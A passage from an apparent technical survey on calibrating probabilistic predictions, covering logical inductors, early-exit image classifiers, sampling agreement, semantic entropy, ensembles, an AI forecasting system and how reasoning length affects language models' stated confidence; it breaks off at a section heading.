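A reasoner can have a terrible calibration record even when its probabilities are right. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each group are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right probability for every statement is 0.5, but each large group outweighs everything before it, so the record looks terrible most of the time. A reasoner could also game calibration by assigning 0.8 to statements it is sure are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore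 prove a stronger result, that no efficient rule based on the history of assigned probabilities can pick out statements whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low in the limit.

All of this holds only in the limit. A trader who makes a fixed profit and then stops has not exploited the market, so the criterion places no constraint on any particular day. If the prices on the first million days were replaced with 0.99 for every statement, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule took any statement and any level below 1, and gave a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. The price of an unprovable statement settles below 1, so for some level it would fall below that level after the given day, which would show that the statement is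 unprovable. Together with a search for proofs, this would decide which statements are provable, and no algorithm can do that.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it finds its probabilities by brute force. The algorithm also gets feedback as proofs settle earlier statements, while a fixed model gets no such feedback unless it runs its own check. The theory shows that a computable reasoner can be calibrated, but it does not predict how much a thousand extra tokens of reasoning should help.

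### Image classifiers that can answer early

Early-exit networks let researchers watch a probability change as computation proceeds. These networks have small classifiers attached to intermediate layers as well as the usual one after the last layer, so they produce a full set of class probabilities at each exit. Training minimises the log loss of all the exits together.

In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an early-exit network called MSDNet on the small images of CIFAR-100. Accuracy and the mean probability of the true class rose at every exit. But for about 25% of the test images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 between an earlier and a later exit, and the network classified about 30% of the images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. For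 one image, the probability of the true class was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero at the last.

A fall in the true answer's probability isn't necessarily a fault, since it also happened with 8,051. But falls this large should be rare. Suppose a jointly calibrated network gives some class a probability of 0.75 in each of 100 images. The average has to stay at 0.75, so even if all the other probabilities rise to 1, at most 26 can later drop to 0.05 or lower. The class would be correct in only about one or two of those 26 images, compared with 75 of the full 100. The true class's probability should therefore drop this far less than 2% of the time, and in the example it did so twice. Jazbec and colleagues showed only ten randomly chosen trajectories, so this is only a hint that the later exits were not simply adding to the evidence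 from the earlier ones.

Nothing in the architecture makes them do so. Each exit computes its probabilities afresh from the features at its own depth, and those features may have lost something that an earlier classifier used. Good's reasoner, by contrast, conditions on everything she has found so far. Jazbec and colleagues made the network cumulative by multiplying the scores from all exits up to the current one:

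p(y) at exit m ∝ Π max(fᵢ(y), 0)^wᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

Here fᵢ(y) is the logit of class y at exit i, and the weight wᵢ grows with depth. A class with a negative logit at any exit gets a factor of zero, so its probability normally stays at zero from then on. The change needs no retraining and left accuracy about the same. The share of CIFAR-100 images with a forgotten correct answer fell from about 30% to 13%, and on ImageNet the probability of the true class did not fall by more than 0.01 for any image.

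Using the product worsened calibration at the early exits, where many classes are still possible and the network is now underconfident. Training the network on the product closed most of this gap, but somewhat reduced accuracy and made improvement less steady. Steady improvement on every input is a stricter requirement than calibration, and a calibrated reasoner cannot always meet it, as the example of 8,051 shows.

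Average calibration error can also grow with depth. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, report that the ECE of a larger MSDNet with eight exits increased from layer to layer on CIFAR-100, even as its answers improved. The deeper exits were markedly overconfident. At the sixth exit, the network was right on 74% of the images and had an ECE of 0.10.

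A calibrated confidence at an early exit doesn't show whether more layers would improve the prediction, which a user with limited computation would want to know. Suppose two pictures both have a confidence of 0.5 halfway through the network. One is too blurred for anybody to identify, and the other is sharp but shows an animal in an unusual pose. More layers may help the network identify the second but can do little for the first, because the information is missing from the picture. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, argue for this kind of reason that calibrating the exits is not enough, and that one also has to consider how much computation continuing would take.

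## Spending computation on more samples and more models

The simplest way to spend more inference computation on a question is to ask it again. Each reply is a draw from the model's own distribution of answers, so the share of replies that give a particular answer estimates the probability g that the model gives it. With k independent replies, the standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from g, is

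√(g(1 − g)/k)

For g = 0.7, the standard error is 0.11 with 16 samples and 0.05 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

As the example of Australia's capital showed, g can differ from the chance that the answer is right. If g is 0.7 on many questions but the model's usual answer is right on only half of them, drawing more samples does not remove the gap of 0.2. The Brier score is then 0.29 plus g(1 − g)/k.

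| Samples | Standard error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.343 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.303 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.292 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.290 |

Reporting 0.5 on all of these questions would score 0.25 without any extra samples.

Small samples have another problem, which more computation does correct. Researchers usually measure agreement as the share of samples that give the most common answer, and this share tends to be too high. With a single sample it is always 100%. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the share is on average 0.69 with 4 samples, 0.60 with 16 and 0.54 with 100. More sampling therefore reduces overconfidence until agreement is close to g.

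### Semantic entropy

Agreement counts only the replies that match one answer and ignores how the others are spread. Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group, and add it to a group if each of the two answers implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement. An answer that fits no group starts a new one.
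3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the token probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes names KRAS G12D. If seven of ten replies name G12C and three name G12D, the entropy based on shares is 0.61. If the three wrong replies name three different proteins, the entropy is 0.94, although agreement is 0.7 in both cases. If all ten replies mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded replies would always have an entropy of 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing.

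Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated until a recalibration curve turns it into one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC across six open models and five question sets was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping, 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's activations, and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The version of semantic entropy that only counts replies did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

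The result depends on which answers the method treats as having the same meaning. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these replies in different groups and so wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

A more basic limit is that the method detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. If the training data taught the model a common misconception, all ten replies may repeat it, which makes the entropy zero.

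### What the measurements show

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the company's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, while smaller models were less well calibrated. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high. The researchers grouped replies by matching their text, which can count different wordings of one answer as separate answers and so hide some overconfidence.

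Agreement did much worse in a later test on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course had collected the replies. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option questions from GPQA.

| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy of the most common answer | ECE | Brier score | Errors when agreement is at least 80% |
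|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 48% |

Always reporting 50% confidence would have given a better Brier score than any row in the table. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, but its answers were no more accurate. Sampling error can't explain its ECE of 0.41, because the standard error for an agreement of 0.89 over 50 samples is only 0.04.

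The format of the questions may explain part of the contrast with SimpleQA. A model that doesn't know an obscure date can guess many different ones, which lowers the agreement among its samples, but a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options. The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also had an ECE of 0.30 on competition problems with a thousand possible answers. The models also differ. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems.

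GPT-4.1 repeated many of its errors across both samples and prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who tried the question with this model got at least 80% agreement among the samples, but at most 30% of the samples were correct. Usually only two or three people tried each question, but they wrote their own prompts. Drawing more samples will only repeat errors like these.

Such errors also limit what a majority vote can do. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of a vote can rise and then fall as samples are added, because a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right on 60% of all questions, a vote of five on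 63%, and a vote of 101 on only 51%. With unlimited samples, agreement is 0.8 on the easy questions, where the vote is always right, and 0.6 on the hard ones, where it is always wrong. The calibration error, which is the average gap between agreement and accuracy, is then 0.4.

Agreement can still be useful for ranking answers, and extra samples improve the ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of samples for three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. It compared three scores: agreement, the average stated confidence of the replies that gave the most common answer, and the mean of those two. The table shows the AUROC of each.

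| Confidence | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Answer agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Answer agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Mean of both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mean of both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Del and colleagues found that combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so it cannot rank the many questions on which both replies match, but stated confidence can break those ties. As the number of samples grew, the two signals became more alike and combining them added less. They didn't measure calibration error, so the mean of the two signals would still need recalibration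 before anyone could read it as a probability.

Letting the model reason before each reply can also change the calibration of agreement. In Ding's data, reasoning lowered the mini model's ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 comparisons, although it usually raised the ECE of the answer-token probability. Reasoning separately for each sample creates more opportunities for different errors, which lowers agreement on wrong answers. But it can also lower agreement on right answers, as when Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning made calibrated base models underconfident.

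For agents, which take a series of actions before answering, agreement between runs was more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing the answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.09 and 0.17 for four models. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, which still answered more than half of the questions.

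### Averaging several networks

Another way to spend computation is to ask several networks and average their probabilities. If M networks give an event probabilities pᵢ with mean p̄, and the outcome is y, then

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average Brier penalty of the individual networks, and the first term on the right is the penalty of their mean prediction. The last term can't be negative, so the mean prediction scores at least as well as the networks do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

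Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell popularized this approach in 2017 as deep ensembles. They trained several copies of a network, typically five, from different random starting weights and averaged their output probabilities. The ensembles had better log loss and Brier scores than single networks, and were less confident on unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of letters shown to networks trained only on digits.

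Dropout sampling is an alternative to deep ensembles that needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on during prediction, running the same input through the network several times and averaging the results. This multiplies the computation needed for prediction but not for training, whereas a deep ensemble multiplies both.

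In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods on data that differed more and more from the training data, such as increasingly distorted images. All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated, but deep ensembles generally held up best, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but fell behind on the shifted data.

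A simple model of shared errors shows why a few members are enough. If each network's probability has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, five networks reduce the error to 0.165, but adding more can't reduce it below 0.155. The networks learned from the same data, so they share many of their mistakes.

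Averaging can make calibration worse even as it improves the Brier score. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two calibrated networks each output 0.8 or 0.2 based on independent clues. When both output 0.8, their average is also 0.8, but by Bayes' rule the two clues together imply a probability of 0.94. When they disagree, the average of 0.5 is correct.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
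| One network | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| Average after recalibration | 0 | 0.118 |

The average is underconfident because it treats the second clue as a repetition of the first. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. But averaging can improve calibration if the members are overconfident. If both networks had reported 0.9 and 0.1 on the same clues, each would have an ECE of 0.10, and their average would have an ECE of 0.03.

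In 2021 Rahul Rahaman and Alexandre Thiery showed that calibrating an ensemble's members before averaging their predictions leaves the average underconfident, so one should recalibrate the average instead. In 2022 Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble could provide much of the ensemble's advantage, including on shifted data.

Training several large language models from scratch is too expensive for most purposes, so users combine models from different developers. These models also share mistakes. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options on GPQA more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models. Agreement between developers' models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

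### A complete forecasting system

The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, combines searching, averaging and recalibration. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe four stages:

1. Ten runs of a language model research the question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again if necessary and gives a probability.
2. The system averages the ten probabilities.
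3. A further model, the supervisor, reads the reasoning of all ten runs, looks for disagreements about facts or base rates, and runs searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if it states high confidence in the revision.
4. Platt scaling moves the result away from 0.5.

The researchers tested the stages on ForecastBench, a public set of questions about events in politics, economics, technology and other areas. The next table gives Brier scores without and with each stage. The comparisons start from different versions of the system, so the gains can't be added together.

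| Stage | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Search directed by the model | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten runs | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with search | 0.1199 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

The gain from averaging, 0.0042, equals the average squared distance between a run and the mean of its group. Single runs therefore typically differ from the mean by about 6.5 percentage points. On a larger set of questions, the Brier score fell sharply from one run to five, and only slightly more from five to fifteen.

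The supervisor's row shows its gain over no averaging. Its gain over the plain average is only 0.0015, and that gain depends on the searches. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

Recalibration took almost no computation and helped more than averaging did. It multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.7 into 0.81. This is the same as temperature scaling with T = 0.58, whereas overconfident classifiers need the opposite correction. Because Platt scaling leaves resolution unchanged, the entire 0.0064 gain comes from better calibration.

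Alur and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to post-training, which they think makes models hedge towards 0.5. Averaging may also contribute, as in the example of the two calibrated networks. Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it. A value fitted on the benchmark did slightly better (0.1071), and one fitted on a different set of questions did worse (0.1104).

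The complete system also scored 0.1076. The benchmark's superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110 based on the median of about eight forecasts per question. The difference isn't statistically significant. Members of the public scored 0.1451, and OpenAI's o3 model alone scored 0.1221. Multiplying the log-odds of the superforecasters' median by 1.72 would have improved its score, so the group was underconfident too. The system still scored better after that correction.

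On 1,610 harder questions from an active prediction market, the system scored 0.1258, which was worse than the market price's 0.1106. A weighted average of the two, with one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the market, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price didn't reflect.

Tests on past events can mislead if a search turns up articles written after the outcome. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked information this way, but removing every suspicious result barely changed the score. They also ran the system on open markets, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that closed within about ten days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show that the system beat the market, but without search the system did much worse than 0.25, the score for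 always answering 0.5. Averaging ten runs can't supply recent news that all of them lack.

### Moving the cost into training

Sampling many replies to every question takes a lot of computation, especially when each reply contains a long reasoning trace. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample in advance, on questions without known answers, and use the results to fit a calibrator that later needs only one reply per question.

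The method samples just two replies to each practice question and records whether the answers match. A single yes-or-no result gives little information about one question. But the chance of a match equals the model's probability of repeating its first answer, so the share of matches among many similar questions estimates the average agreement on them. If 100 first replies score about 0.9 based on their token probabilities, and the second reply matches in 72 cases, the calibrator changes 0.9 to 0.72. Isotonic regression fits the whole curve from scores to match rates in this way.

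A second version trains a small classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the replies will match, then recalibrates the classifier's output on separate questions. The researchers tested both versions on nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions, using 400 practice questions each time. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of model and question set.

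| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the whole reply | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on matches | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Trained classifier, recalibrated on matches | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Trained classifier, using correct answers as labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

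The hundred samples were no better calibrated than the recalibrated single reply, but they separated right answers from wrong ones far better. In this experiment, extra computation at answering time improved resolution, while a correction that takes little computation was enough for calibration.

A calibrator trained to imitate agreement can have a lower ECE than agreement itself, possibly because it gives the same confidence to questions where agreement is too low and questions where it is too high. Suppose agreement is 0.4 on some questions, where the model is right half the time, and 0.9 on equally many others, where it is right 80% of the time. The ECE of agreement is then 0.1. A calibrator that can't distinguish the two groups gives both the average agreement, 0.65, which is also their combined accuracy, so its ECE is zero.

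Zollo and colleagues prove that their calibrator's confidence approaches the average agreement between a model's two replies as the number of practice questions grows. They can't guarantee that it approaches accuracy. If a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, the two replies match and the calibrator learns to report high confidence.

The practice questions used to fit the calibrator also have to resemble the later ones. When the researchers fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, recalibration worsened the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.101 to 0.140. The version with a trained classifier had an ECE of 0.095. Agreement over 100 samples, which is measured anew for each question, had an ECE of 0.035.

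## Spending computation on longer reasoning

A model can also use extra computation within a single reply by writing a longer reasoning trace before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether this makes its confidence more reliable. They have mostly studied stated confidence because developers of commercial reasoning models seldom give access to token probabilities.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

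Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion weights. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. The researchers prompted every model to reason about the question, then about its own confidence, and then to pick one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). The ordinary models therefore also reasoned step by step, but more briefly and directly.

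In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows two of the pairs on factual questions. R1-Distill-Qwen is a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from its larger model R1.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
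| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.777 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.643 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.721 |

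On NonambigQA, both reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts but better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement there. The main difference was how widely the models spread their confidence. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the two levels centred on 85% and 95% for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale but rarely went below 55%, which is a disadvantage on NonambigQA, where half of its answers were wrong. Its Brier score there was 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.250 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

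In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC, though its Brier scores were still worse. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model's stated confidence tended to be 95% when the result it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the closest one. The options thus provided some information about whether its answer was right.

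The count of 33 probably includes a mistake. The tables give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every set of questions, so one row is almost certainly a copy. Without the duplicate row's six comparisons, the reasoning models did better in 27 of 30. The error matters beyond its effect on the count because Qwen3 can switch its long reasoning on and off with the same weights, which would have made it the cleanest comparison in the study.

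### What the trace contributes

To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace off at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, and made the model state its answer and confidence at that point. They used the factual questions because accuracy on those questions changes little with the length of the trace. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the models were given more of the trace. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores were best with no trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen, the score improved from 0.365 without reasoning to 0.241 with the full trace, while accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 49.1%.

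This test compares a model with itself, so differences in training can't explain the result. But reasoning models are trained to answer after a complete reasoning trace, and some of the poor early scores may occur because interrupting the trace partway through puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen, then asked that model for a new answer and confidence. One kind of edit removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed the alternatives the model considered and its backtracking, leaving a straight argument for the final answer. In a third version, they cut off the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence.

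| Trace | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA | AUROC on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

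Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 72% and 73% for all the edited traces, so removing the alternatives hardly changed the answers, but it eliminated most or all of the improvement in ECE. Some of this loss is expected, because reading only the arguments for an answer makes anyone more confident in it. The drop in AUROC is better evidence that the alternatives carry information about which answers are right, because a uniform rise in confidence wouldn't cause it. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at ranking its answers, because on TriviaQA it almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right.

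Ordinary models can benefit from the same style of reasoning without any training. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompt as examples, GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126. The other two models improved less, with Qwen2.5-Instruct falling from 0.309 to 0.269 and EXAONE-3.5 from 0.326 to 0.279. But when the researchers made a reasoning model continue after it had finished, by adding the word "Wait", its calibration did not reliably improve further.

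Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, suggest that traces help because a long trace does the same job as drawing many samples. In their account, the model writes down several candidate answers, and its stated confidence summarises how well the chosen one compared with the rest. They tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen with 270 factual and mathematical questions. They controlled the trace's length by cutting it off when the budget ran out and adding "Wait" if the model stopped early.

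With no reasoning, the model was right on 41% of the questions and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63% and AUROC to 0.80. On the factual questions, AUROC improved with longer reasoning even though accuracy did not.

If traces work like samples, stated confidence should be about as informative as semantic entropy for the same number of tokens. Podolak and Verma compared a trace of about 220 tokens with the semantic entropy of ten short answers, which together used a similar number of tokens.

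| Method | Accuracy, factual | AUROC, factual | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy still separated right from wrong answers better, but the trace also produced more right answers. The AUROC figures are not strictly comparable, because each method scored its own answers. On mathematics, three quarters of the short answers were wrong, and those errors may be easier to detect than the ones that remain after reasoning.

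Podolak and Verma then gave only the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the final answer. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-Distill-Qwen's own stated confidence. They conclude that R1-Distill-Qwen cannot simply report a hidden estimate of its uncertainty, and that the uncertainty has to appear in the text first.

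The experiment shows that the trace contains enough information to do as well as the model's own confidence, but it doesn't rule out another signal in the network. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they ordered many questions differently. The earlier experiments on Gemma, and the models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy, also point to an internal signal in other models. A model without that training may have such a signal and not use it when it states its confidence.

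The stated confidences were also far from calibrated. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen's average stated confidence was about 95% when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong. Its accuracy was 63%, so its overall average confidence was about 89%, and its ECE must have been at least the difference, 0.26.

### Low, medium and high effort

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much each of two commercial models from early 2025 reasoned. They used the low, medium and high effort settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet token limits that they estimated to match those settings. They averaged the results over the two models.

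- On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several unstated steps, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more.

Calibration improved with effort when averaged over all five sets in the study. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Besides the SimpleQA result, the main support for this is that as effort increased, more answers fell between 90% and 95% confidence, and answers in that range became less accurate.

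Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This is weaker evidence of worse calibration than it seems, because when every answer in a set is wrong, the ECE is just the average confidence, which can rise even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 100 answers at low effort and 60 are right. At high effort it gives 80% confidence and 80 are right, including the original 60. The model is calibrated both times, but its confidence on the 20 questions it always gets wrong has risen by 20 points.

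A model can also use extra computation to review a finished trace. Mei and colleagues started a new session, showed the model its earlier trace and answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In a neutral version of the prompt, they only asked it to think about the trace. In two stricter versions, they told it to find the flaws, and in one of these they also hid the confidence it had stated before.

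The stricter reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. On one GPQA chemistry question that all the models got wrong, o3-mini's stated confidence was initially 95%. It was still 95% after the neutral review, but 75% when the model was told to look for flaws and 80% when its earlier confidence was also hidden. Claude's stated confidence rose from 90% to 95% after every kind of review.

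It is unclear whether reviewing helped o3-mini and R1 recognise their mistakes. All the models answered fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so any instruction that makes an overconfident model less confident will lower its ECE on that benchmark. On the easier StrategyQA, the review with hidden confidence slightly raised the average ECE. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, which would have shown whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones.

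### Factual questions and missing information

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found worse calibration in small reasoning models on factual questions. They compared ordinary models with models fine-tuned on reasoning traces and models also trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On mathematics, science and logic puzzles, both kinds of reasoning model had a lower ECE than the ordinary ones. On SimpleQA, however, the ECE was 0.623 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and 0.702 for the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It was 0.624 for Skywork-32B, which adds reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions that includes recent events and false premises, the same three models had ECEs of 0.438, 0.483 and 0.442.

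The small reasoning models also declined to answer far less often. On the two factual sets together, the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, declined to answer 2,492 questions, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63 for Skywork-32B. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on questions that a model attempted, so the ordinary model's figures leave out many of the questions that were hardest for it. They therefore repeated the comparison on questions that all the models of the same size had attempted. The distilled model was still worse calibrated than the ordinary one, but the gap was smaller.

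The largest models showed the opposite pattern. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model of similar size. R1 was also more accurate, at 30% against 21%. R1's training did not continue directly from V3's, so the two models differ in more than reasoning.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. They used ClimateX, a collection of statements from climate reports labelled with the experts' confidence in each, and added statements on human and planetary health. Recent reasoning models correctly judged the experts' confidence 48.7% of the time, while accuracy with a search tool was 89.3%. Beyond a modest budget, longer reasoning brought diminishing and then negative returns, and the models became systematically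 overconfident.

ClimateX is an unusual test because the model must judge how sure other people were, not how likely its own answer is to be right. The model falls short because it lacks a fact about a particular report, not because its reasoning is unfinished, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that a model can solve by working through them.

### The words that extend a trace

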